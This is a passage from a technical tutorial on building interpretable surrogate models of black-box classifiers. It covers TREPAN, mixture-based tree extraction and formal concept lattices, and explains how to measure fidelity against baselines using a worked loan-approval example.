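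TREPAN's queries could also repair the filtered loan data. Suppose TREPAN starts from the same 12 inputs and has already split on income. Savings and a guarantor each occur in half of the 12 inputs, and TREPAN draws them independently, so half of the applicants it generates at this node have exactly one of the two. The classifier approves these applicants, which lets TREPAN find the combined question. Ignoring how features go together helps here because filtering created the link between savings and guarantor.

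The test in step 6 asks for 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching a leaf get the same answer. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives a formula for the number of unanimous answers this takes,

$$m_L = \frac{z^2(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated share of exceptions and $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, the formula gives 52 answers. The test can therefore overlook small groups. If the network treats 3% of the applicants at a leaf differently, 52 random queries miss all of them about one time in five.

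### What TREPAN achieved

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where copying of a gene begins), recognising protein-coding DNA, and predicting the party of US representatives from their votes. The networks had a single hidden layer with at most 40 units, which is tiny by today's standards. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with those of C4.5, which learned from the recorded outcomes.

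| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network's errors that TREPAN repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | about 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | about 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 83% |

The last column follows from the others. Each task has two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. On promoters they disagree on 14.3% of inputs, and the network is 3 points more accurate, so the tree is right and the network wrong on (14.3 − 3.0)/2 = 5.65% of inputs. The network is wrong on 9.4% of inputs in total, so the tree repeats only about 40% of its errors. Someone using this tree to look for the network's mistakes would miss more than half of them, even though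 its fidelity is 85.7%.

Craven and Shavlik did not compare TREPAN with a tree fitted to the relabelled training inputs alone, so these results do not show how much of the fidelity came from the extra queries. Craven made this comparison a year later on six tasks, with trees of up to 31 questions and at least 10,000 inputs per question. Without extra queries, fidelity was clearly lower on heart disease, promoters and a task about stress in English pronunciation. It hardly changed on voting or protein coding, which already had 20,000 examples.

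On the sixth task, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, the trees were considerably better without the extra queries. Many features of a telephone line depend on one another, so drawing them separately produced misleading samples, according to Craven. Drawing every feature uniformly, ignoring its observed frequencies, was far worse still on this task. A builder who knows only the published statistics for each feature also risks misleading samples and should compare trees grown with and without the extra queries, using realistic inputs if any are available.

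Two of TREPAN's refinements made little difference in Craven's tests. Re-estimating the marginal distributions at some nodes, meant to capture part of the dependence between features, barely changed fidelity. Always expanding the worst leaf did about as well as growing the tree level by level, though expanding one leaf at a time gives finer control over the tree's size.

### Sampling from a mixture

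Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, model the inputs better by fitting a Gaussian mixture to the training inputs. The mixture describes the inputs as several overlapping clusters, each with a bell curve for every feature. Features are independent within a cluster, but the clusters together can capture some of the links between features. For example, one cluster might contain people with high incomes and large savings, and another people with low incomes and small savings.

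At each node, the conditions on the path confine every feature $x_i$ to a range from $s_i$ to $t_i$, which may be unbounded. To sample inputs that satisfy them, the algorithm first reweights the clusters:

$$w_j^{\text{new}} \propto w_j \prod_{i} P_{ij}$$

Here $w_j$ is the original weight of cluster $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that feature $i$ falls between $s_i$ and $t_i$ in that cluster. This probability is the area under the feature's bell curve over that range. The product of these probabilities over all features is the probability that an input from the cluster reaches the node. The algorithm picks a cluster at random according to the new weights, then draws each feature from the part of its bell curve inside the allowed range.

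Every input drawn this way reaches the node. An older method, the born-again trees of Breiman and Shang (1996), draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the node. If one input in a thousand reaches a node, that method needs about a thousand draws for each usable one, so its deep nodes still run short of data.

The algorithm then chooses the feature $i$ and threshold $t$ with the highest Gini gain,

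$$G(i,t) = H(C) - H(C \wedge x_i \le t) - H(C \wedge x_i > t)$$

$$H(C) = \Big(1-\sum_y \Pr[f(x)=y \mid C]^2\Big)\Pr[C]$$

where $C$ stands for the conditions on the path and $f$ for the black box. With unlimited queries, these probabilities would be exact. Bastani and colleagues call the tree that would result the exact greedy tree. In practice they estimate the probabilities from $n$ samples per node.

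### What the theorem proves

Bastani and colleagues prove that the extracted tree converges to the exact greedy tree as $n$ grows. For any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, a large enough $n$ ensures that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the two trees agree on at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of inputs drawn from the mixture. The theorem does not specify how large $n$ must be.

The theorem does not establish how closely the exact greedy tree matches the black box. If the loan tree is limited to one split, it splits on income and approves every applicant who has an income. More queries make this choice of split more certain, but the tree still wrongly approves applicants with an income and nothing else. Agreement is also measured on the fitted mixture, which may differ from the real population.

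Greedy growth can also miss rules that depend on two features together. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have either savings or a guarantor, but not both, and half of all applicants have each, independently. Knowing only one of these facts leaves the chance of approval at one half. Neither question has any gain, so an exact greedy algorithm stops before using either, although a tree with three questions would match the lender perfectly. With a finite sample, the estimated gains would rarely be exactly zero, and the algorithm might find the rule by choosing a question that looked slightly useful by chance.

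The theorem also assumes that no two questions tie for the highest gain. Bastani and colleagues consider exact ties very unlikely in practice, but in the loan example the questions about savings and guarantor tie. More queries would not settle which one comes first, so two builders with unlimited queries could end up with different trees.

### Fidelity, stability and readers

Bastani and colleagues found their trees more faithful than CART's on all 12 combinations of dataset and black box they tested. In the workshop paper, they describe the CART baseline as a tree fitted to the training inputs using the black box's answers as labels, so the comparison shows what the extra queries add. The gains were mostly modest. On six classification problems, fidelity rose by between 0.003 and 0.082, measured by the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The largest gain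 was for a random forest on prostate cancer, from 0.818 to 0.900. That dataset has only 97 patients, so extra queries should help most there.

A small difference in fidelity can have a large effect when a shadow model is used in place of the original. The workshop paper includes a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The extracted tree agreed with the controller in 86.8% of test states and the CART tree in 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart themselves, the extracted tree earned an average reward of 190.0, close to the controller's 200, while the CART tree earned 35.6. The CART tree probably made mistakes that compounded or came at more critical moments, which the agreement rate does not measure.

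To measure stability, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. For each pair of trees, they counted how often questions at the same position used the same feature and threshold.

| Samples per node | Bastani and colleagues' trees | Born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Their method is much more stable than born-again trees, but even with 20,000 samples per node, a third of the questions differed between two trees on average. Readers should therefore not attach much importance to any one question in a single tree. The trees' fidelity did not necessarily vary as much, because two trees can contain different questions and still make nearly the same predictions.

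In their user study, 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about a diabetes tree with 31 nodes, counting leaves, and about a rule list, a series of if-then rules read from top to bottom. They answered more accurately with the tree, although it was much larger ($p = 0.02$). On a question about which parts of the model applied to patients with a certain characteristic, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list. A similar comparison for the pole-balancing controller found no significant difference.

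The study supports the claim that people with technical training can follow a tree of this size, but it gives little evidence about doctors or loan applicants. Bastani and colleagues also checked whether correct answers about the tree were correct about the forest. This was true for all four diabetes questions they could check. Correct answers about the rule list were also correct about the forest for three of those four questions.

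The diabetes tree also revealed a suspicious pattern in the forest, which classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on how to prevent diabetes. The forest predicted the real outcomes poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24, but a shadow model can still accurately describe how such a model classifies patients.

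### How large should the tree be?

A larger tree can usually match the black box more closely, but it is harder to read. In Craven's tests, fidelity on the pronunciation task kept rising up to the limit of 31 questions. Extra queries make large trees safer to grow because they provide plenty of data for choosing each question. On the heart disease and promoter tasks, trees grown without extra queries often became less faithful as they got larger.

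Craven limited the tree to the largest size a reader would accept, grew it one question at a time, and measured the fidelity of every intermediate tree on a held-out tenth of the training data. TREPAN then returned the most faithful tree. A builder who wants a shorter explanation could instead take the smallest tree that is nearly as faithful.

The number of questions in a tree can be a misleading measure of its size. Craven's promoter trees averaged 11.7 questions, but those questions mentioned features 105.5 times, about nine per question. The C4.5 trees for the same task mentioned features only seven times. Many different combinations of conditions can satisfy a single question such as "are at least four of these nine conditions true?"

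A small tree sometimes loses little of importance. Craven applied TREPAN to a network that controlled elevators and got a four-question tree that chose the same action as the network about 90% of the time. They disagreed mostly where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally. In the loan example, by contrast, the close calls are the only cases that show a guarantor can replace savings. The builder should check which inputs a small tree gets wrong before deciding it is large enough.

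State and colleagues define a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same answer as the leaf. If a loan tree splits only on income, and all 16 inputs are equally likely, leaf fidelity is 100% for its rejections and 75% for its approvals. The builder can print these numbers on the tree so that readers know which rules to doubt.

### Optimal and neural trees

Greedy growth was a practical choice because finding the best tree of a given size is hard. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Solvers have improved a lot, though. Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. They also describe SPLIT, a 2025 method that uses exact search near the top of the tree and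 greedy growth near the leaves, which makes it much faster.

Such a solver uses the black box's answers as labels and searches for the tree with the highest fidelity on the inputs it receives. It would find the rule of the lender that requires either savings or a guarantor, but not both. It would not recover the missing guarantor condition from the filtered loan data, because a tree with two questions already fits all 12 inputs, so the builder still has to choose good queries.

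Vidal and Ferry also discuss decision diagrams, in which branches can merge. Merging pools the inputs from different branches, so fewer nodes run short of data. A diagram can also express some rules, such as "at least five of these ten conditions", far more compactly than a tree that tests one feature at a time.

Neural trees replace each yes/no question with a gradual one. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses them as local shadows. The method fits a greedy tree to inputs near the one being explained, converts it into a small neural network, and adjusts all its questions together to match the black box. Fidelity was measured as the share of variation in the black box's output that the shadow accounts for. The neural tree had higher fidelity than the greedy tree on all eight datasets. On California house prices, it scored 0.960, compared with 0.890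 for the greedy tree.

Despite this gain, the explanations were less stable than the greedy tree's on six of the eight datasets, and on images of digits stability fell from 0.961 to 0.816. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that more variation can raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but a user who runs the method only once doesn't get that benefit. The soft questions are also harder to read, because a neural tree lets several paths contribute to the answer instead of sending each input down a single path as an ordinary tree does. For a global shadow meant to be read as rules, a greedy or optimal tree is still the better choice.

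### Newer ways to choose queries

*Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* (2025) describes a method that chooses each query so that the answer rules out about half of the trees that fit the answers so far. The method recovered a hidden tree from more than 10¹⁵ candidates with few queries. If every query halved the candidates exactly, about 50 would be enough for 10¹⁵. The method assumes that the black box is itself a tree of limited depth with yes/no features, which is true of the loan classifier but not of most neural networks.

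Another approach sends difficult cases back to the black box. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), the black box is a large language model that supervises another system. The tree starts with short rules and lengthens one only when the language model's answer contradicts it. It uses a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode, and otherwise sends the case to the language model. This keeps the tree small where the answers are simple, but the method works only for someone who can keep querying the black box, which an applicant with only a printed tree cannot do.

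Language models can also build shadow models. In a test reported in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built surrogates of 32 medical models using only queries, in a median of 16 minutes. The surrogates' log-odds differed from the medical models' by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for surrogates built by a human analyst. The language model did worst on neural networks, where the average difference was 0.269. These figures measure differences in log-odds, so they cannot be compared with TREPAN's percentages of matching answers.

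## Building and reading a concept lattice

Patir and colleagues use concept lattices as their second kind of shadow model. A concept lattice records every combination of features that some group of applicants shares, so unlike the tree grown from the filtered loan data, it does not require a choice between savings and a guarantor. The mathematician Rudolf Wille introduced the underlying method, formal concept analysis, in 1982.

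### Contexts, concepts and implications

The method starts from a formal context, a table of which objects have which yes/no attributes. For example, the 12 loan inputs that pass the 0.7 confidence threshold reduce to six kinds of applicant if we leave out the phone contract, which the classifier ignores.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Guarantor | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | reject |
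| 2 | no | yes | no | reject |
| 3 | no | no | yes | reject |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | reject |
| 5 | yes | no | no | reject |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | approve |

For a set of objects $A$, let $A'$ be the attributes that all of them have. For a set of attributes $B$, let $B'$ be the objects that have all of them. A formal concept is a pair $(A, B)$ with

$$A' = B \quad\text{and}\quad B' = A$$

where $A$ is the extent and $B$ the intent. Neither set can grow: no other object has all the attributes in $B$, and the objects in $A$ share no further attribute.

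Applicants 2, 4 and 6 have savings, and they have nothing else in common, so they form a concept whose intent is just "savings". Starting from income and savings gives a different result. Only applicant 6 has both, and applicant 6 also has a guarantor, so the intent has to include the guarantor. The table has six concepts in total:

| Extent | Intent |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | nothing |
| 2, 4, 6 | savings |
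| 3, 4, 6 | guarantor |
| 5, 6 | income |
| 4, 6 | savings, guarantor |
| 6 | income, savings, guarantor |

One concept lies below another if its extent is a subset of the other's, which also means that its intent is larger. The concepts, ordered this way, form the concept lattice. The concept "savings, guarantor" lies below both "savings" and "guarantor", whereas a node in a tree has only one parent.

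An implication $X \to Y$ holds in a table if every object with all the attributes in $X$ also has all those in $Y$, that is, if $X' \subseteq Y'$. In this table, "income and savings imply guarantor" holds because applicant 6 is the only one with both an income and savings, and also has a guarantor. "Income and guarantor imply savings" holds too. All other implications between the three features follow from these two.

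Both implications are false for the classifier's input space, which includes applicants with an income and only one of the other two features. The 0.7 threshold removed these applicants from the table, so the implications describe the filter, though a reader could easily mistake them for facts about the lender or its customers. When the table includes all eight kinds of applicant, there are eight concepts and neither implication holds.

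Adding "approved" as a fourth attribute produces rules about the classifier's answers. "Income and savings imply approved" and "income and guarantor imply approved" both hold in the table and are true of the classifier, so the lattice keeps the guarantor rule that the tree lost. "Approved implies guarantor" also holds in the table, but it is false of the classifier. The lattice doesn't show which rules are false. The outsider can expose this one by querying an applicant with an income and savings but no guarantor, which the classifier would approve.

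### Cut points

Most real data contain numbers, which the builder first has to turn into yes/no attributes. One way is to divide each variable's values into ranges, as Patir and colleagues do with insulin levels (below 16, from 16 to 166, and above 166 mIU/L). Another is to use thresholds such as "at least 16" and "at most 166", which can both be true of the same value and so describe the range between them. Hanika and Hirth (2023), in *Conceptual Views on Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, describe this conversion as an interpretation that depends on the analyst's subjective decisions.

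Cut points matter because a single exception breaks an implication. Suppose a lender's classifier counts income only if it is at least 25,000 a year, but the analyst's table has the attribute "income above 20,000". An applicant with savings who earns 22,000 has this attribute but is rejected. If the table includes such an applicant, the implication "income above 20,000 and savings imply approved" fails, and no other implication can express the lender's rule exactly. Likewise, if a network's output changes at an insulin level of 100, attributes with cut points at 16 and 166 cannot show the change.

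*Using Formal Concept Analysis to Explain Black Box Deep Learning Classification Models* (Sangroya, Anantaram and colleagues, 2019) takes its ranges from a medical ontology, a formal catalogue of terms and their relationships. The ontology classifies a diastolic blood pressure below 70 as low and above 100 as high. Doctors will recognise these ranges, but the network's answers may change at different values. A follow-up, *Guided-LIME* (2020), uses implications in the training data to choose which records LIME explains. It converts the numbers "in an ad-hoc way" and notes that a more formal method would keep the conversion from corrupting the lattice.

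A builder who can only query the black box could instead find where its outputs change and put the cut points there, as Pereira and colleagues do when they divide features into bins. This takes more queries, and the cut points may look odd to readers, but the attributes are more likely to fit what the classifier does.

### Why lattices grow so large

A table with $n$ attributes can have up to $2^n$ concepts. A table with only $n$ objects reaches this maximum if each object lacks exactly one attribute and no two lack the same one. For any set of attributes $B$, the objects that have all of $B$ are those whose missing attribute lies outside $B$, and the attributes they share are exactly those in $B$. Every set of attributes is therefore the intent of a concept. A table of this kind with 20 rows and 20 columns has 1,048,576 concepts.

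Real tables usually have fewer concepts, but still far too many to read. Hanika and Hirth convert a textbook table of 14 days, described by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, into 12 threshold attributes. The resulting lattice has 108 concepts, while a decision tree for the same days has seven leaves.

### Classifying with one lattice per class

To use lattices as a classifier, the builder splits the table by class and makes one lattice for each. A new record goes to the class whose intents match its attributes. The version that Kwuida and Ignatov (2021), in *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning*, describe works as follows:

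1. List the non-empty intents of each class's lattice.
2. Discard an intent if any example of the other class has all of its attributes. The remaining intents are the class's hypotheses.
3. For a new record, find every hypothesis whose attributes it has.
4. If these all belong to one class, assign the record to it. If they belong to both, call the record contradictory, and if there are none, call it undetermined.

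Kwuida and Ignatov apply this to eight past borrowers, four good and four bad. One hypothesis for a good borrower is a high salary, and one for a bad borrower is having only a secondary education. A new applicant with a high salary and only a secondary education fits both, so the method doesn't classify them. A decision tree would have classified the applicant as good or bad, depending on which attribute it split on first.

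The table for the loan classifier needs attributes for what applicants lack as well as for what they have. With these attributes and all 16 inputs included, the smallest hypotheses for approval are "income and savings" and "income and guarantor", and the smallest for rejection are "no income" and "neither savings nor a guarantor". Together, these four hypotheses are equivalent to the lender's rule.

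With only the 12 inputs that the filter kept, the one remaining approval hypothesis is "income, savings and guarantor". Lacking any one of the three becomes a hypothesis for rejection, because the table no longer has an approved applicant who lacks savings or a guarantor. The lattice classifier then wrongly rejects all four inputs that the filter removed, while the tree built from the same data gets only two of them wrong.

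If the attributes for what applicants lack are left out, the approved applicant has every attribute that a rejected applicant has, so no rejection hypothesis survives. The method then classifies the four removed inputs as undetermined, along with every applicant the lender actually rejects. The choice of attributes therefore determines whether the method makes a mistake or gives no answer.

### Lattices from training data

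Sangroya and colleagues tested class lattices on a diabetes dataset. They trained a neural network on 540 records and tested it on 150. They then divided the same training data into patients with and without diabetes and built a lattice for each group.

| | Network | Lattices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 73% |
| Precision (share of diabetes answers that were right) | 77% | 72% |
| Recall (share of diabetic patients found) | 63% | 90% |

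These lattices were trained on the recorded diagnoses, not on the network's answers, so they are a second classifier trained on the same patients. Sangroya and colleagues don't report how often the two agree. With accuracies of 70% and 73%, they could agree on anywhere from 43% to 97% of the test records. In terms of recall, the lattices found 90% of the diabetic patients and the network found 63%, so the two gave different answers for at least 27% of those patients.

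Their method of explaining the network adds to the problem. It changes one feature of a record at a time and checks whether the lattices' answer changes, but it queries the network only on the original record. If the lattices relied on blood pressure and the network ignored it, the explanation would still include blood pressure.

It is also unclear how the lattices classify a record. In the text, a class matches if one of its intents contains all the record's attributes, but in the printed algorithm the record has to contain all the intent's attributes.

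The seven published implications are also inconsistent. Two have the same premise and conclusion, but one has a count of 41 patients and the other 178. Five of the seven, including the one with a count of 178, require different ranges of blood pressure or body mass index, so no patient could fit more than one of these five. Their counts should add up to no more than the 540 training records, but they add up to 713. Overall, this work gives weak evidence about what the network does.

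### Lattices from synthesized records

Patir and colleagues use the same kind of lattice but build it from synthesized records that the network labelled with confidence. This is an improvement because the lattices now reflect the network's answers. They applied the method to a network trained on the diabetes data and scored each feature's importance for each class.

| Feature | Score for diabetes | Score for no diabetes |
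|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 92.19 | 35.29 |
| Insulin | 81.25 | 21.32 |
| Blood pressure | 78.13 | 27.21 |
| Age | 70.31 | 22.79 |
| Skin thickness | 46.88 | 19.85 |
| Body mass index | 40.63 | 20.59 |

Patir and colleagues do not define the score. If they followed the earlier procedure, it is the percentage of records for which changing the feature changed the lattices' output. Every score corresponds to a whole number of records out of 64 for diabetes and 136 for no diabetes, so the scores probably come from 200 records, although they synthesized 10,000 per class. For diabetes, insulin would then lead blood pressure by only two records, 52 to 50.

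The ranking has some independent support. Patir and colleagues also shuffled each feature's values and measured how much this reduced the network's own performance. The four most important features were again glucose, blood pressure, insulin and age.

The example rules are harder to believe:

- An insulin level between 16 and 166 implies no diabetes.
- A blood pressure between 60 and 90 and an age between 20 and 60 imply no diabetes.
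- An insulin level above 166, a glucose level between 140 and 200 and an age above 60 imply diabetes.

Taken literally, the second rule means that glucose does not affect the network's answer for anyone aged 20 to 60 with a blood pressure in that range. Yet glucose has the highest score, and the decision tree that Patir and colleagues trained on synthesized data splits on it first. The rules may allow exceptions, or the synthesized data may contain few confident diabetes records in these ranges. If the table behind a rule contained only one class, any set of attributes would imply that class. Patir and colleagues do not report how many records support each rule or give a separate fidelity figure for the lattice.

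### Testing a rule on real patients

An analyst could test whether the insulin rule holds for the network by querying it on real patients who were not in its training data and whose insulin level is between 16 and 166. The patients' true diagnoses don't matter, because the rule is about the network's answers. If the network answers "diabetes" for even one of them, the rule is false as an exact implication.

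The rule may still be useful if exceptions are rare. To check, the analyst should compare the share of "no diabetes" outputs in this group with the share among all patients. If the network outputs "no diabetes" for 75% of the group and 70% of all patients, knowing that a patient belongs to the group does little to help predict the output.

If there are no exceptions, the analyst needs to have checked at least 59 patients to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the network breaks the rule for 5% or more of such patients. An outsider without patient records could set insulin within the range and draw the other features from published statistics, but this would test the rule on a made-up population.

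### Synthesizing records that respect the data

Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah (2022), in *A Novel Approach to Explainable AI using Formal Concept Lattice*, start from real data and use implications to decide which new records are realistic:

1. Build a lattice from the real records and list the implications between features, along with the number of records that support each one.
2. Keep the implications whose support reaches a chosen cutoff.
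3. Generate every combination of feature values that breaks none of them.
4. Query the black box on all these records and build a new lattice from them.
5. Pass each answer up the lattice to every concept whose extent contains the record.

After step 5, each concept holds all the answers given to its records. If there is only one answer, the concept's intent implies it. If an answer is missing, the intent rules it out. In the full loan table, the concept "income and savings" has only approvals, so it gives a rule, while the concept "income" has both answers and gives none.

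Their example is a table of seven animals with nine yes/no features. Four of the animals live in water, and none of those four gives birth to live young. "Lives in water implies no live birth" therefore has a support of 4. As the cutoff rises, fewer implications remain and the method generates more records:

| Cutoff | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records generated | 7 | 7 | 8 | 42 | 192 | 256 |

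At a cutoff of 6, the only remaining constraint is that every animal has a skeleton. The other eight features vary freely, which gives $2^8 = 256$ records, many of them for animals that could not exist. At a cutoff of 1, the method generates only the original seven animals, so it provides no information about how the black box classifies other animals. Any cutoff up to 4 excludes whales, which live in water and give birth to live young. No cutoff separates real regularities from coincidences in a small sample, because support measures only how often a pattern occurs.

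The method can repair the filtered loan data. "Income and savings imply guarantor" has a support of 2 among the 12 inputs, one with a phone contract and one without. The filter's other false implications also have a support of at most 2. A cutoff of 3 discards them all, so the method generates all 16 inputs and the new lattice contains the lender's whole rule. At a cutoff of 1 or 2, the method would keep the filter's false implications and query only the same 12 inputs.

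### What the sanity tests can show

Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah tested their method on a known formula with four features, each a whole number from −5 to 5. The formula assigns class 1 when

$$-F_0 + 2F_1^2 - 3F_2^3 + 4F_3^4 > 0$$

and class 0 otherwise. They generated all $11^4 = 14{,}641$ possible records. In one test, they divided the formula by 10, which changes no answer, and the explanation they compared stayed the same. In another, they reversed the sign of every term, and the explanation switched classes.

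The method was almost certain to pass both tests. It uses only the black box's answers, so the same answers must produce the same lattice. Reversing the signs reverses every answer except where the formula gives exactly zero. The tests are a reasonable check for programming errors, and they show that the explanation depends on the model. They cannot show how well the rules hold for records outside the lattice, because there were none.

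A second experiment used a decision tree that sorts animals into seven classes. With a cutoff of 1, the method queried the tree only on the original records and found the rule "two legs imply bird or mammal". The tree doesn't test for legs. Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah defend the rule by noting that every two-legged animal in the data produces milk or has feathers, and the tree tests for both. The rule therefore holds for these animals, but the tree would classify a two-legged land animal with a backbone and no milk, feathers or fins as a reptile. Like the false loan implication, the rule depends on which records are in the table.

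### Conceptual views of tree ensembles

For a random forest, the analyst can take the cut points from the model. Hanika and Hirth use the conditions that the forest's trees test, such as "humidity at least high", as the attributes of the table. They call the resulting lattice a conceptual view of the forest. The method requires access to the trees, so it does not work when the analyst can only query the model.

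A record's attributes depend on which of several views is used. In the tree predicate view, a record has an attribute only if a tree tested that condition on the record's path and found it true. In the interordinal predicate view, a record has an attribute whenever the condition is true of it, even if no tree tested that condition on the record's path.

The choice of view affects the rules someone reads from the lattice. In the 14-day weather example, one path to the answer "don't play" has four conditions, which the tree predicate view shortens to "windy and high humidity". Hanika and Hirth suggest using this shorter description when a day's outlook is unknown. But of the three windy, humid days in the table, one is overcast and has the answer "play". The tree doesn't test wind on that day's path, so the day lacks the attribute "windy" in this view. The interordinal view is the better choice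 for rules about the records themselves.

These lattices also grow quickly. On a dataset of 1,728 cars, forests of up to ten trees produced about 5,000 concepts in the smallest view and 200,000 in the interordinal one. To explain a forest of 100 trees, Hanika and Hirth chose 19 representative cars and four features, and kept only concepts shared by a minimum number of cars. This gave two diagrams of 25 concepts each, one per class. In another diagram of representative cars, they found that at least medium safety implies at least medium maintenance cost. The choice of cars could have created this implication, as the threshold did in the loan data, so it needs to be checked against all 1,728 cars.

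### Recent lattice methods

*Model-Agnostic Explainability for Multi-Label Classification via Formal Concept Analysis* (Radja, Djouadi and Tabia, 2025) builds a small lattice around each prediction. The method takes the 10 to 100 records most similar to the one being explained and builds the lattice from the classifier's predictions for them. The classifier can give each record several labels, so each attribute of the table pairs a feature with a label. The method then looks for the smallest sets of features sufficient for a label.

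A record gets a mark for a feature and a label only if it has both, so the pairing hides counterexamples, which are records with the feature but not the label. In Radja and colleagues' own example of six records, the method names a feature as sufficient for a label even though only one of the three records with the feature has the label. They claim high local fidelity but report no agreement rate. The number of explanations also grows with the size of the neighbourhood. For one programming question, the number of sufficient sets for the label "mysql" rose from 1 with 10 neighbours to 45 with 100.

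Building only part of the lattice takes less computation. In *CNC-TP*, Souissi, Boissier and Meddouri (2026) rank the features by how well they separate the classes and generate concepts only from the best ones. Each concept becomes a rule that predicts the most common class in its extent, and the method classifies records by a vote among the rules. A rule can have exceptions. In the paper's weather example, "rainy" leads to "play" although one of the three rainy days was a "no". The method leaves a record unclassified if no rule covers it, which would be useful in a shadow model because readers could see which records the rules don't cover. Souissi and colleagues train it on recorded classes, which the builder of a shadow model would have to replace with the black box's answers.

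Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, use a lattice to train an image classifier. They train its early layers to predict general sets of attributes and its later layers to predict more specific ones. For example, an early layer might predict "animal" and "vertebrate", which dogs, cats and tigers share, and a later layer might add "feline", which only the cats and tigers share. This gives a developer a network whose intermediate layers make predictions that people can read, but it doesn't help an outsider who has only a finished black box.

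## Measuring fidelity

The rules in a tree or lattice explain the black box only if they give the same answers, so the builder has to measure how often they do. This takes five steps:

1. Name the population that the explanation is about, such as the people who apply to the lender.
2. Draw fresh inputs from that population.
3. Query the black box and the shadow on every input.
4. Compare their answers, overall and class by class, and compare the score with that of a trivial baseline.
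5. Report the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of inputs.

Measuring fidelity doesn't require true labels, so an outsider who doesn't know which applicants repaid can still do it. Inputs are fresh if the builder used them neither to fit the shadow nor to choose its size. A large tree can memorise its training inputs, so a high score on them is poor evidence of fidelity on other inputs. Choosing the size causes a milder form of the same problem. When TREPAN returns the intermediate tree that scores highest on held-out data, that tree probably came out ahead partly by luck, so its score on those data is likely to be slightly too high.

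### The choice of population

Write $b(x)$ for the class that the black box gives to input $x$ and $s(x)$ for the shadow's. Fidelity under a distribution of inputs $\mu$ is the probability that the two agree:

$$F_\mu = \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\,[\,s(x)=b(x)\,]$$

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a more general definition that allows other measures of similarity between answers. A copy's score depends on the input distribution $\mu$ unless the copy matches the original on every possible input, in which case its fidelity is perfect under every distribution.

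The tree grown from the filtered loan data approves applicants with both an income and savings, so it differs from the classifier only on applicants who have an income and a guarantor but no savings. Its fidelity is one minus those applicants' share of the population.

| Inputs | Share with income and guarantor but no savings | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 inputs that pass the 0.7 threshold | 0% | 100% |
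| All 16 possible inputs, equally likely | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| A population in which such applicants are common | 30% | 70% |

All three scores are correct. Burger calls the distribution of training inputs the fitting distribution and the distribution of test inputs the evaluation distribution. If a builder synthesizes new test inputs but filters them with the same threshold, the two distributions are the same and the tree still scores 100%.

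Real records are the natural choice for explaining how a lender treats its customers, but they can miss parts of the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, warns that a copy can have high fidelity on ordinary test data even when no test record reaches some branches of the original tree. Some researchers therefore also test on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) does this for copies of random forests and finds that the two fidelity scores are often close. The loan tree shows that they can also differ, and an auditor could tell from a large gap whether the shadow fails mostly on common inputs or mostly on rare ones.

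### Agreement and baselines

Patir and colleagues measure fidelity as the agreement rate, the number of matching answers divided by the number of records. They write that a high value is enough to be confident that the shadow closely approximates the black box. How high it has to be depends on how easy agreement is. A model that rejects every applicant can be built without querying the loan classifier, yet it agrees with the classifier on 10 of the 16 inputs, or 62.5%.

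Skill corrects for this by comparing the shadow's disagreement $D$ with that of a baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{D(\text{shadow})}{D(\text{baseline})}$$

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement equal to the baseline's, and a negative value means worse agreement than the baseline's. The loan tree disagrees with the classifier on 12.5% of the 16 inputs and the baseline on 37.5%, so the tree's skill is 1 − 0.125/0.375 = 0.67. Suppose another 20% of applicants have an income and savings in the population where the tree's fidelity is 70%. The classifier then approves half of all applicants, so the baseline of rejecting everybody disagrees with it on 50%, and the tree's skill is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4.

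Baselines matter most when one class is rare. If a lender's classifier approves 4% of applicants, a shadow model that rejects everybody has a fidelity of 96%. A tree with 97% fidelity has a skill of 0.25, because it closes only a quarter of the gap between that baseline and perfect agreement.

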